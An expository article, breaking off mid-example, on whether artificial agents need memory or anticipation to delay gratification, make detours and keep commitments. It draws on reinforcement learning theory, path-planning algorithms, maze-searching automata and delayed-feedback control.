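# Whether artificial agents need memory and anticipation to delay gratification and keep commitments

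## Delayed gratification, detours and commitment, and what could produce them

Delayed gratification is giving up a smaller reward now to get a larger one later. Psychologists began testing children for it around 1970, other researchers have tested apes, crows and parrots, and computer scientists now test artificial agents, which are programs or robots that sense their surroundings and act on them. A related behaviour is the detour, a route to a target that leads away from it for a time. Another is commitment, which means keeping to a chosen course because one chose it, even when comparing the options again would favour another. In people, all three seem to draw on memory of what one decided and some idea of what is coming, but it is much less obvious that an artificial agent needs either.

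*Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) describes a waiting test. A simulated four-legged animal stands in an arena with a small piece of green food in front of it and a larger piece of yellow food on top of a slowly descending pillar. Eating the green piece ends the episode (one run of the test), but eating the yellow piece does not, so the agent can get both only by waiting for the pillar to come down and eating the yellow piece first. At higher difficulty, the pillar descends more slowly.

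Quite different mechanisms could make the animal stand still until the yellow food arrives, though anyone watching would probably call it patient. The program might simulate the pillar's descent and compare outcomes, or it might have stored a decision to wait. It might also have only a fixed response, learned in training, to hold still whenever yellow food is overhead.

### How the three behaviours differ

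Delaying gratification means passing up a smaller reward for a larger, later one, taking a detour means following a longer route to a goal, and commitment means not reopening a choice. An agent can show any one of these without the others. The animal under the pillar only has to stay put, so it takes no detour. A robot that drives round a fence to reach its charger gives up no smaller reward on the way. Neither has to be committed to anything. If waiting is the best option at every moment, an agent that compares its options afresh each moment will also wait. Commitment is evident only when a fresh comparison would favour a different option. Such cases are central to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention.

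Learning agents often explore by trying random actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of methods for learning from reward, explains that an agent that draws a new random action at each step tends to dither, going back and forth and getting nowhere. The remedy it describes is to draw a number of steps along with the action and repeat the action for that long. This is about the simplest form of commitment one could build. During those steps, the agent may continue with an action that its own estimates rank below another, simply because it has started. To do so, it has to store the action and the number of steps left.

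Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, divide delayed gratification into delay choice, where the subject picks between an immediate and a delayed option, and delay maintenance, where the subject must keep waiting while the immediate reward stays within reach. The pillar test involves delay maintenance, because the green food is available the whole time and a single lapse ends the run.

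Detour tests go back to the early twentieth century, when the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put chimpanzees, dogs and chickens in front of a wire fence with food behind it (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017, *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*). He thought that having to move away from the food was a good test of whether the animal had first worked out the solution in its mind. The waiting tests come from Walter Mischel and his colleagues at Stanford University, who left young children alone with a treat and promised them a better one if they waited until the experimenter came back, up to fifteen minutes later. A child could end the wait at any time by signalling. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to agents that run on language models.

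### Reward, discounting and the price of waiting

At each time step $t$ an agent receives an observation $o_t$ (a camera image, for instance), takes an action $a_t$, and gets a reward $r_t$, a number that scores what has just happened. Later rewards usually count for less. The return from step $t$ onward is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. One can also read $1-\gamma$, as Murphy does, as the chance that everything stops at the next step, which makes discounting look less like impatience and more like prudence.

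A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from the information it has; in the simplest case, $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. The value function $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ gives the total discounted future reward that an agent following the policy can expect from each situation $s$.

An example with invented sizes shows how discounting affects the pillar test. In Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz's scoring, a green piece earns its size and a yellow piece earns half its size. If the green piece has size 1 and the yellow piece size 3, grabbing the green food earns 1 and waiting earns 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. This ignores the few steps between the two meals and the environment's small rewards for other things. If the pillar takes $k$ steps to come down, waiting is better when $2.5\,\gamma^k > 1$, which holds for up to 91 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 8 with $\gamma = 0.9$. So an agent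 with $\gamma = 0.9$ that takes the green food rather than wait 20 steps has made no mistake by its own standard. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) makes the general point that what counts as optimal depends on $\gamma$. An observer who sees the agent grab the food therefore cannot tell whether it failed to anticipate the later reward or discounted it steeply.

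Test designers can also penalise or reward waiting directly. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the older environment, in which the score drops slightly at every time step, by a total of one point over a full-length episode, unless the experimenter switches off the time limit. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz's version instead gives the agent a small reward for each step. An agent in their version gains points even while standing still, so its waiting is weaker evidence of delayed gratification than waiting in the older environment.

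Discounting also determines whether an agent that chooses to wait will keep waiting. At the pillar, an agent that prefers waiting at the start will prefer it at every later step, even with no record of its decision. This is because the green food is always one unit away from being eaten, while the yellow food gets closer with each step, which makes waiting more attractive.

If the smaller reward is also delayed, an agent's preference may change as that reward gets closer. Take an agent that can have 1 unit in 10 steps or 2 units in 15. Under the exponential discounting described above, the later reward is always worth $2\gamma^5$ times the earlier one, so the agent's preference never changes. Hyperbolic discounting is steep over short delays and gentle over long ones, and Miller and colleagues report that it fits animals better. A common formula divides a reward by $1 + kD$, where $D$ is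 the delay and $k$ sets the steepness. With $k = 1$, the smaller reward is worth 0.09 at the start and the larger 0.13, so the agent prefers the larger. One step before the smaller reward arrives, they are worth 0.50 and 0.29, so the agent will switch to the smaller one unless something holds it to its earlier choice.

### Memory inside the agent and outside it

A memoryless (or reactive) controller acts on the current observation alone, $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. A stateful controller has internal variables $z_t$ that persist over time. It updates them by some rule $z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$ and acts on them, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. The usual example is a recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its own activity back into itself. An intermediate option is to give the controller its last few observations at once, which provides memory over a short, fixed period.

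The word "memoryless" can be misleading, because a trained network does, in one sense, contain many traces of its past, since training set all its connection strengths. But if those strengths stay fixed while the agent acts, they hold no record of what happened ten steps ago in the current run. The dispute about memory concerns information about the current run.

An agent can also have external memory, which consists of traces that it leaves in its surroundings and later senses, such as a trail, a marker at a dead end, or written notes. An earlier action $a_{t-n}$ thus affects a later observation $o_t$. Even if the controller is strictly reactive, the agent and its traces together carry information forward.

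How much this matters depends on what the agent can observe. Under full observability, the current observation contains everything that matters for the choice, or $o_t = s_t$, where $s_t$ is the state of the world. Under partial observability, it is only an incomplete view of the state, $o_t = O(s_t)$. Murphy's example is an image of a door that could belong to many different places, each calling for a different action.

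Whether the pillar test requires memory depends on which pillars the agent meets. A single camera frame shows how high the yellow food is but not whether it is moving. Height is enough if every pillar comes down, but if some never move, the agent needs two frames to tell whether waiting is worthwhile. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz's test bench can also black out the camera for periods during any of its tests. During a blackout, the image is the same whether the yellow food is about to land or has hardly moved.

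### Foresight while acting and foresight beforehand

Run-time anticipation is computing or representing future events while acting. Compiled anticipation is a fixed response that reflects foresight exercised earlier, during training, evolution or design. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, illustrates both. To choose a move, it plays out many possible continuations, uses a neural network to judge where they lead, and favours the moves that hold up best. This is run-time anticipation. As Murphy explains, training then pushes the same network to reproduce the search's preferences among moves. With the search switched off, the network still proposes a move from the current board, based on what earlier searches found and without playing anything out. This is compiled anticipation.

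Researchers in reinforcement learning draw a similar distinction between decision-time planning and background planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a decision-time planner as an agent that uses a world model to improve its behaviour while it interacts with its environment, and a background planner as one that uses the model to improve itself at other times. (A world model is information in the agent from which one can predict what would follow from its actions.) Compiled anticipation is broader than background planning because it can arise without a world model. For example, an agent trained only by trial and error on the pillar test will sometimes wait by chance, collect more reward, and become more likely to wait the next time.

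A stored value function has features of both. It predicts future reward, and the agent may consult it at every step. But it returns a single number that doesn't represent the pillar or the food, and the agent can look that number up without working out what happens next. It fits better on the compiled side, though someone who counts any use of a prediction as anticipation would disagree. Part of the dispute over whether patient agents "look ahead" is about what counts as anticipation.

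### Three answers

One answer is that an agent needs both memory and anticipation. Nothing in the present rewards it for waiting, so something inside it has to stand in for the future reward. *A Comparison of Detour Behaviors in Some Marine and Freshwater Fish Species* says that to make a detour, an animal must suppress the pull of the goal, plan a route, and probably keep the goal in mind once it is out of sight. The "probably" is fair because the strength of the argument depends on whether the goal stays visible. The argument is strongest when the goal disappears on the way, since the surroundings may then offer nothing to steer by, and weaker when the goal stays visible throughout behind a transparent barrier.

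Others hold that reactive systems can do these things without memory or anticipation. Kabadayi and colleagues point to robots that solved a hidden-goal detour about as well as chicks do, with no internal representation of where the goal was. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) describes waiting in simulated foragers, some of which had feed-forward networks, which carry nothing over between moments. Foragers that received their own satiety as an input often stopped in front of food and ate it only later. They did this only when satiety was already high, apparently because part of a meal that took them past the maximum of 100 would have been wasted. Foragers with this input spent more than twice as much time standing still as those without it. The recurrent foragers, which had memory, wasted more food than the feed-forward ones.

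A satiety gauge seems to be a record of recent meals, which would mean the memory has moved from the network into the body. But this doesn't support the claim that the controller needs a memory of its own.

The remaining answer is that it depends on the task. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) restates the standard result that when an agent observes the full state and discounts exponentially, some optimal policy uses only the current state. When the agent observes only part of the state, the past can provide information that the current observation lacks. This explains why both other camps can point to good examples. The weakness of this answer is that one can nearly always make a situation fully observable on paper by including the relevant history in the "state", as when a designer adds a clock or a gauge to the inputs. "It depends" is therefore informative only if one first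 fixes what the agent senses and then says which tasks need memory.

### What could decide between them

A memoryless controller that shows a behaviour in a given task disproves the claim that the behaviour requires memory in that task. It shows only what is possible, as Kabadayi and colleagues note about the robots, which leave open how chicks produce the behaviour. Showing that memory is required takes a proof, for a stated task and stated observations, that no memoryless policy does as well as one with memory. Failure to train a memoryless policy that does as well is weaker evidence, since the training may have been poor.

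The direct test of whether an agent uses memory is to give it the same observation after different histories. If its actions differ by more than chance would explain, it is using information it retained from earlier. Experimenters can also remove the memory, a procedure called ablation. If performance then drops, the agent relied on its memory, but an agent trained without memory might have learned another way to do the task.

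Anticipation is harder to detect from behaviour alone. One test is to change the consequences after training, for example by making a pillar stop halfway, and let the agent learn of the change without experiencing the outcome. An agent that predicts outcomes as it acts can adjust at once if its model takes in the change, whereas one following a response fixed during training will act as before. Another test is to find a representation of future events inside the network, alter it, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

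Scores alone can be misleading evidence of delayed gratification. *Flower*, a game in *Superstition in the Network* (2019), rewards players for letting flowers ripen before picking them. The learning agent did worse the longer it trained, because it got faster at collecting flowers and picked them before they ripened. Some planning programs did better, but probably because they were slow to reach the flowers, which gave them time to grow.

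To test for commitment, the experimenter has to make the chosen course worse than an alternative partway through, then compare the agent with a second one that has the same position and prospects but made no earlier choice. If both carry on, the course may still look best to them, but if only the first does, it is carrying on partly because of its earlier choice.

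## Mathematical results on when memory is needed

An agent that sees the full state and discounts exponentially needs no memory to act optimally. This is a standard theorem about Markov decision processes (MDPs), decision problems where the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A policy that uses the entire history or randomizes may do equally well but never better. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) starts from this result.

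### Why the current state is enough

Suppose two agents reach the same state by different routes. From then on, the same actions have the same consequences for both. Their earlier rewards may differ, but nothing they do now will change those. Exponential discounting also makes them weigh the future in the same way. So whatever is the best way to continue for one agent is also best for the other, and each state $s$ has a single best achievable value $V^*(s)$. This value satisfies the Bellman equation:

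$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of ending up in $s'$. The right-hand side doesn't include the agent's past. An agent acts optimally if it always picks the action with the largest value in the brackets, and it only needs to know $s$ to do this.

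The argument assumes that the equation has exactly one solution. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) gives the usual proof for equations of this kind. Substituting any guess at the values into the right-hand side produces a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state, the new ones differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the guess enters only through the term that $\gamma$ multiplies. Repeating the substitution therefore makes all guesses converge to the same solution. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 repetitions cut the error to less than 1% of its original size.

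Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait three steps for a reward of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth $3 \times 0.9^3 = 2.187$, so the best memoryless policy is to wait. The same is true for any discount factor above about 0.69. The agent has no reason to change its mind while waiting, since the reward of 3 is worth 2.43 after one step and 2.7 after two. It also doesn't need to see how many steps remain, because waiting is the right action at every step.

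A delay before the reward does not by itself create a need for memory. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with trained agents in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*. They delayed each reward by a fixed number of steps in two tasks that an agent can solve from its current observation. Networks with memory did no better than a plain feed-forward network. Longer delays made the policy for one task harder to learn, but not harder to carry out.

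An agent needs memory when its observations arrive late. If camera images reach a robot three steps late, the robot has to know what it did during those steps to work out where it is now. Liotet explains that adding these actions to the last observed state gives an ordinary MDP again, so the theorem applies to the enlarged state, but the robot still has to store the actions. He also proves that the best achievable return falls as the delay grows, so even perfect memory doesn't make up for late information.

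Deadlines can also create a need for memory. If the run in the example ends after two steps, waiting earns nothing. An agent that sometimes has two steps left and sometimes ten therefore needs to see a clock or count its steps. The theorem also does not cover discounting that makes preferences reverse over time.

### A cue that is gone by the time of the choice

Now suppose a light comes on briefly before the choice. Green means that the reward of 3 will come after three steps, and red means that nothing will come. The two colours are equally likely. The light is off by the time the agent chooses, so both cases look the same. If the agent declines the reward of 1, it cannot take it later.

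An agent that always takes the 1 earns 1. One that always waits earns $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2.187 \approx 1.09$. If it stores a single bit, the colour of the light, it can wait after green and take the 1 after red, which earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2.187 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \approx 1.59$$

Tossing a coin does not help the memoryless agent. If it waits with probability $p$, it earns $1.09p + 1 \times (1-p)$ on average. This is a weighted average of 1.09 and 1, so it can't exceed 1.09. The coin has no connection with the light, so the agent waits equally often after green and after red.

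This result depends on the offer lapsing. Suppose instead that the 1 stays available until the agent takes it, which ends the run. An agent that takes it with a probability of about 9% at each step now earns 1.18, because it often waits long enough to get the 3 but eventually takes the 1 if the 3 never comes. An agent that forgets the colour but counts the steps earns more, because it can wait three steps, take the 3 if it has come, and otherwise take the 1.

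| What the agent does | Offer lapses | Offer stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always waits for the 3 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Randomises in the best way, without memory | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| Counts steps but forgets the colour | 1.09 | 1.46 |
| Remembers the colour | 1.59 | 1.59 |

Memory helps only if situations that look alike require different actions and the agent's past contains information that distinguishes them. In the original waiting example, the agent didn't need to see the countdown because every stage required the same action. If no light had ever come on, an agent with a perfect record of its past would earn no more at the moment of choice than one with no memory.

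Wang and colleagues describe a task's demand for memory by listing the past moments needed to predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current moment is enough. In one of their examples, a T-shaped maze, the agent gets an instruction at the start, walks down a corridor of length eight, and earns a reward only if it turns in the correct direction at the end, so it has to remember the instruction. In another task, the agent has to repeat what it observed four steps earlier. This measure can overstate the memory an agent needs to act. When a reward arrives $k$ steps late, predicting it requires information from $k$ steps ago, even though the best action depends only on the current moment.

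### How much a memoryless policy can lose

In the cue example, lacking one bit reduces the agent's reward by about a third. Singh and colleagues constructed a case with a much larger loss. An agent has two actions and is in one of two states that look identical. In each state, one action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns $-R$ and leaves it where it is. The two actions swap roles between the states.

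A deterministic memoryless policy must always repeat one action, because the agent's observation never changes. At best it earns $R$ once and then $-R$ at every later step. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted total is $-8$, whereas an agent that could see the state would earn 10. Choosing at random with equal probability earns 0 on average. An agent that stores only its last action can alternate between the two actions. It then makes at most one mistake, on the first step, and so earns at least 8.

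Singh and colleagues conclude from this example that confusing just two states can reduce reward by an arbitrarily large amount, that a randomised memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than any deterministic one, and that even the best randomised memoryless policy can do arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the state. The size of these losses is less important, since raising $R$ makes any of them larger. The more important results are that the best deterministic memoryless policy does worse here than tossing a coin, and that one bit of memory recovers nearly all the lost reward.

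Kaelbling (1996) gives an example of an agent trying to reach a printer, in which any deterministic policy without memory takes an infinite number of steps on average. This can happen when two stretches of corridor look the same but the printer is to the east of one and to the west of the other. A fixed response to "corridor" will be wrong in one of them every time. A random response will eventually get the agent to the printer.

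Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard. Littman (1994) proved that the problem is NP-hard, as both Kaelbling and *Learning Policies with External Memory* report, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. With 20 observations and 4 actions, there are about a trillion deterministic policies. A fully observed problem of that size has just as many, but the Bellman equation makes it unnecessary to try them all, because a single policy is best in every state. Singh and colleagues show that such a policy may not exist when part of the state is hidden. In their example, the agent has only one real choice, and favouring either action raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another.

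These are worst cases, however. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable tasks, and that some learning methods are good at finding such policies. An agent's incomplete view is therefore not enough to show that it needs memory to do well.

How much memory an agent needs depends on the problem. *My Brain is Full* (2013) points out that a policy with $k$ memory states is the same as a memoryless policy for a larger problem, whose states are pairs of a world state and a memory state. In the cue example, the larger problem has a "green" and a "red" version of the moment of choice, and the agent can tell them apart. No fixed $k$ is enough for every problem, because the optimal policy under partial observability may be infinitely large (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013). For example, an agent that gets a faint, unreliable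 hint at every step may have to track the exact balance of the evidence, which can take infinitely many values. Meuleau and colleagues therefore look for the best policy of a given size. That problem is also intractable in general, but they got good results by restricting it further.

### Getting out of a U-shaped obstacle

In a detour, the agent often can't see the layout of the obstacles. For example, an agent starts at (0, 0) and its target is at (10, 0). Between them is a thin U-shaped wall that opens toward the agent. Its back runs along $x = 5$ from $y = -3$ to $y = 3$, and its two arms reach back to $x = 2$. If the agent always moves to reduce its distance to the target, it walks straight into the U and stops at (5, 0), 5 units from the target. It stays there because every way out first increases that distance. Moving one unit sideways along the wall would increase it to 5.10, and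 going round the tip of an arm, at (2, 3) or (2, −3), would increase it to 8.54.

The agent still gets stuck if it follows the wall when blocked and heads for the target again as soon as the way is clear. It turns left, follows the back wall to the corner, and starts along the inside of the arm. There, the straight line to the target is briefly free, so the agent leaves the arm and runs into the back wall again, and it repeats this loop forever. If the arm were the only wall, heading for the target at that point would be right. The agent's position and contact with the wall are the same in both cases, so it can distinguish them only by its earlier collision with the back wall.

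Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, asked how little knowledge and memory would guarantee success. Their agent is a point in a plane with obstacles of any shape. It knows its own coordinates and those of the target, and it notices an obstacle only on touching it. It can store a few computer words. Their algorithm Bug2 works as follows:

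1. Move along the straight line from the start to the target. On reaching the target, stop. On hitting an obstacle, record the place as the hit point and go to step 2.
2. Turn left and follow the edge of the obstacle until one of three things happens.
   - The agent reaches the target, and stops.
   - It meets the start–target line again at a point closer to the target than the hit point, and the way along the line is free. It then leaves the obstacle and returns to step 1.
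   - It arrives back at the hit point without having found such a place. The target is then unreachable, and the agent stops.

The agent has to store three pairs of coordinates and one bit. The coordinates give the start, the target and the latest hit point, and the bit records which of the two steps the agent is carrying out. The start and target fix the line and stay the same throughout the run, while each new hit point replaces the old one. The agent keeps no map, list of obstacles or record of its path, and the rule of always turning left is built in.

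Bug2 cannot loop forever, because the agent always leaves an obstacle closer to the target than where it hit it, and the next hit point is closer still. In between, the agent may move much farther away. In the U-shaped example, it hits the wall at (5, 0), goes round the upper arm, and comes down the far side of the back wall until it meets the line again, then walks straight to the target. Its distance from the target rises from 5 to 8.54 on the way, but the agent only compares its present position with a stored one and does not predict that moving away will help.

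In this example, the agent would have escaped even without comparing distances, because it meets the line again only on the far side. The comparison matters when the obstacle curls round behind the start. Without it, the agent would meet the line behind its starting point, find the way toward the target clear, and walk back to the same hit point repeatedly.

An agent with memory can still take an inefficient route. Bug2 covers 22 units in the U-shaped example, while the shortest path for someone with a map is about 12.4. The same paper's more cautious algorithm, Bug1, goes all the way round each obstacle before returning to the point nearest the target, and covers 46 units. Lumelsky and Stepanov also prove that for any algorithm there are scenes in which the path is at least about as long as the straight-line distance plus the perimeters of the nearby obstacles. They let the algorithm run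 in an imaginary corridor, then keep as real obstacles only the parts of the walls that the agent touched. The proof applies to any method that lacks complete information about the scene, so a larger memory would not remove this lower bound.

Much of Bug2's success also comes from its sensors. LaValle (2020) points out in *Planning in Unknown Continuous Environments* that an agent that senses the distance and direction of its goal effectively has coordinates for every place it visits. A robot that calculated its coordinates by adding up its own movements would need memory for those too.

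### Replacing memory with a map

If the obstacles are known in advance, an agent can get round them without memory. Around 1990, the engineers Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon developed navigation functions, which assign a height to every point that a robot can occupy. The heights vary smoothly, the target is the only low point, and the edges of the obstacles are the highest places. A robot that always moves downhill will reach the target from almost any starting point. From the rest, it will head to a saddle point, where the ground is level but falls away on either side. Every navigation function has saddle points when there are obstacles, but they are unstable, so a slight push will send the robot on.

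The length of the shortest obstacle-free path to the target is a simple substitute for such a function, though it isn't smooth everywhere. In the U-shaped example, this length is about 12.4 at the starting point, 13.1 at the inside of the back wall, and 8.8 at the tip of either arm. An agent that reduces this length at every step heads straight for one of the tips and never enters the U. The routes around the two arms are equally long from the starting point, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between them.

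Although the same path is a detour in straight-line distance, it always brings the agent closer to the goal by the better measure. The theorem about MDPs applies here because the agent's position is the full state while the obstacles stay put, and the heights serve as a value function. The agent needs no memory because someone who knew the obstacles worked out the heights beforehand, which makes this a case of compiled anticipation. If somebody then adds a wall, the heights are wrong and the agent may get stuck, whereas Bug2 would go around the new wall.

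### Mazes that defeat any fixed memory

Bug2 needs only a few stored numbers because its agent knows where the target is. Without that knowledge, the agent has to search, and no fixed amount of memory is enough for every maze. A finite automaton is a controller with a fixed number of internal states. The mathematician Lothar Budach proved in the 1970s that every finite automaton has a trap, a maze whose exit it never reaches. In the version studied in *On Reduction of Automata in Labyrinths* (Kilibarda, 2017), the automaton senses which of the four compass directions are open, then changes its internal state and either moves in one of those directions or stays put.

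An automaton with, say, 50 states must repeat one within 50 steps. If its surroundings look the same each time, it will then go through the same cycle again, and someone who knows the automaton can build a maze that keeps it in the cycle. For any automaton, however many states it has, Kilibarda constructs building blocks to replace the passages of a maze without dead ends. If we look only at its moves between the original junctions, the automaton then always takes the first turning to the left, always takes the first to the right, or stops moving. In the first two cases, it behaves like someone walking with one hand on the wall, who can circle an island of walls forever without seeing the rest of the maze.

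In Budach's theorem, the maze that an automaton cannot search depends on the automaton. For any given finite maze, one can build an automaton with enough states to search it, so no single finite maze is unsearchable for every automaton. The theorem also applies only to deterministic automata. An agent that takes a random open passage at every junction will eventually visit every part of any finite maze, even without memory, though it may take a very long time.

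A deterministic search needs only a little more memory. Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen showed in 1978 that an automaton can search any maze on a flat grid if it has a counter that can grow as large as necessary. *Algorithms for maze searching* explains the method. The agent uses the counter to track its latitude, meaning how far north or south it is of its starting point. It also counts right turns minus left turns, so it can tell which way round it went when it completes a loop. The count is 4 for a clockwise loop and −4 for an anticlockwise one. These leave different remainders when divided by 3, so the agent needs to store only the remainder, which has three possible values.

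The agent can use latitude and turns to find one particular corner of each obstacle, the westernmost of its southernmost corners. It then acts as if a thin wall ran south from that corner to whatever lies below. These imaginary walls join all the obstacles to the outer boundary, so an agent that follows the wall without crossing them goes round every obstacle in one long loop instead of getting caught circling one. Adding zigzags takes it to every square without a map. For a grid of a million squares, a map of which squares are open would take a million bits, but the counter needs only about 20.

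How much a team of automata can explore depends heavily on whether it has a compass. Ilcinkas (2004) reports in *Graph Exploration by Automata* that Blum and Kozen also showed that two cooperating automata can explore every grid maze if they know north, south, east and west, but that no two automata can explore every graph, meaning an arbitrary network of junctions and passages. Rollik (1980) proved in *Automaten in planaren Graphen* that without a compass, no finite team of automata can explore every graph drawn on a flat surface.

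### Marks and trails

The extra memory can also be outside the agent. According to Ilcinkas, Blum and Kozen showed that a single automaton can explore all grid mazes if it carries two pebbles that it can put down, recognise and pick up again, and Hoffmann proved in 1981 that one pebble is not enough. A pebble's position can hold more information in a bigger maze because there are more places to put it, whereas the automaton has a fixed number of internal states.

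Pebbles can also guide an automaton's route. *Traversing Directed Eulerian Mazes* (2002) deals with mazes of one-way passages in which every junction has as many ways in as ways out. In both of its algorithms, a finite automaton marks one exit of each junction with a pebble and uses the pebbles to direct its route on later visits. With the better algorithm, it goes through every passage only three times. The whole record of the search is spread over the junctions, and the automaton has to sense only the part at its current junction.

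Prior knowledge can reduce the number of marks an agent needs, as a map of the obstacles removed the need for Bug2's hit point. *Power of a pebble* (1998) considers a robot that has to map an unknown network of one-way passages. If the robot knows an upper limit on the number of junctions, it can map the network efficiently with one pebble. Without that limit, the number of pebbles it needs grows extremely slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of junctions. For four billion junctions, that double logarithm (to base 2) is about 5.

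Some organisms also use external memory to make detours. Reid and colleagues (2012) studied the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled organism without a brain, by placing it in a U-shaped trap with food on the other side. It leaves a trail of slime as it moves and tends to avoid places already covered in slime. On a clean surface, it usually escaped the trap and reached the food. When the researchers first coated the whole surface with slime, it succeeded much less often. The coating did not change the organism or its senses, but it hid the organism's own trail, so the organism could not distinguish places it had visited from places it had not.

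Near the closed end of the U, the attraction of the food pulls the slime mould toward the wall, just as the rule of reducing distance keeps the simple agent at (5, 0). But slime gradually covers the ground there, and the organism moves to cleaner ground even though this takes it further from the food. Unlike Bug2's agent, which needs coordinates to use its stored hit point, the slime mould can use its record without them because each part of the record lies at the place it marks.

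## Mathematical results on when anticipation is needed

A robot that moves downhill on a prepared map of heights does not need to look ahead, because whoever prepared the map already did. Some other tasks seem to require the agent itself to predict. The simplest is control with delayed observations, where the agent has to act on a situation it has not yet seen.

### Acting on late observations

When a primate reaches for something by sight, visual feedback may arrive 200 to 300 milliseconds late. A fast arm movement takes only about 150 milliseconds, so it may be over before vision can help correct it. In *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model*, Volkinshtein and Meir (2018) asked what a controller must contain to cope perfectly with such a delay.

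In the simplest example, the controller acts on a single quantity $x$ with a command $u$ between −1 and 1, and $x$ changes at the rate $-x + u$. A constant command therefore pulls $x$ gradually toward $u$. The task is to bring $x$ to a given target as fast as possible. A controller that measures the current $x$ can do this simply by applying +1 when $x$ is below the target and −1 when it is above.

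Suppose observations arrive half a time unit late, and the latest one shows $x = 0$. If the controller has been pushing with +1 since that observation was made, $x$ is now $1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 0.39$, and if it has been pushing with −1, $x$ is now about −0.39. When a new target of 0 comes in, the right command is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. The latest observation is the same in both cases, so the controller has to remember its recent commands, like the robot with late camera images. With this record, a controller in a deterministic system can always calculate the current state and act as if there were no delay.

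Volkinshtein and Meir also prove, in the other direction, that if a controller never fails, its memory and latest observation together must determine the current state. They call this having a forward model. Suppose the memory and latest observation were identical in two situations where $x$ differed. The controller would then give the same command in both, whatever the new target. But for a target halfway between the two values of $x$, the correct commands are opposite, so the controller must fail in one of the situations.

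The proof covers deterministic systems and controllers that perform every possible sequence of tasks exactly right. It also assumes that for any two states, some task requires a different first command in each. If the tasks don't meet this condition, a controller may not need a model. For example, if the only targets are −1 and 1, it can set its command equal to the target, because pushing at full strength toward that end is right from any state. This controller performs perfectly without memory, despite the delay.

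"Forward model" here requires only that some function yields the current state from the memory and the latest observation. A list of recent commands is enough, because anyone who knows how $x$ behaves could calculate the current state from that list and the latest observation. The controller need not do this calculation as a separate step. The prediction covers only the time from the latest observation to the present.

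### The good regulator theorem

The idea that good control requires a model is older. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The two-target controller makes this look doubtful, unless "model" is defined very loosely.

The main objection to Conant and Ashby's theorem is that it proves something narrower than it appears to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret the policy's assignment of actions to states as a model, but the policy could assign the same action to every state. If the best thing to do with a valve is always to leave it open,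 a valve fixed open counts as a model of the whole plant, although nobody could learn from it how the plant behaves.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set a stricter standard by asking whether one can calculate, from an agent's policy alone, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They assume a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and acts deterministically.

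The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A basic goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by carrying out every step of a repair or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

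For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success need only be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. With $\delta = 0.1$, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

For example, suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 whenever a robot pushes it, and closes again by itself. An investigator who doesn't know this probability tells the robot to press either button A or button B and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it presses A and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it presses B and the door opens more than $k$ times. It cannot affect how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome.

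| $k$ | Door opens at most $k$ times | Door opens more than $k$ times | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

The investigator raises $k$ from 0 and notes where the robot changes from B to A. Here it changes at $k = 3$, which gives an estimate of 3/10. The investigator needs to see only the robot's first action for each goal and never has to watch it push the door.

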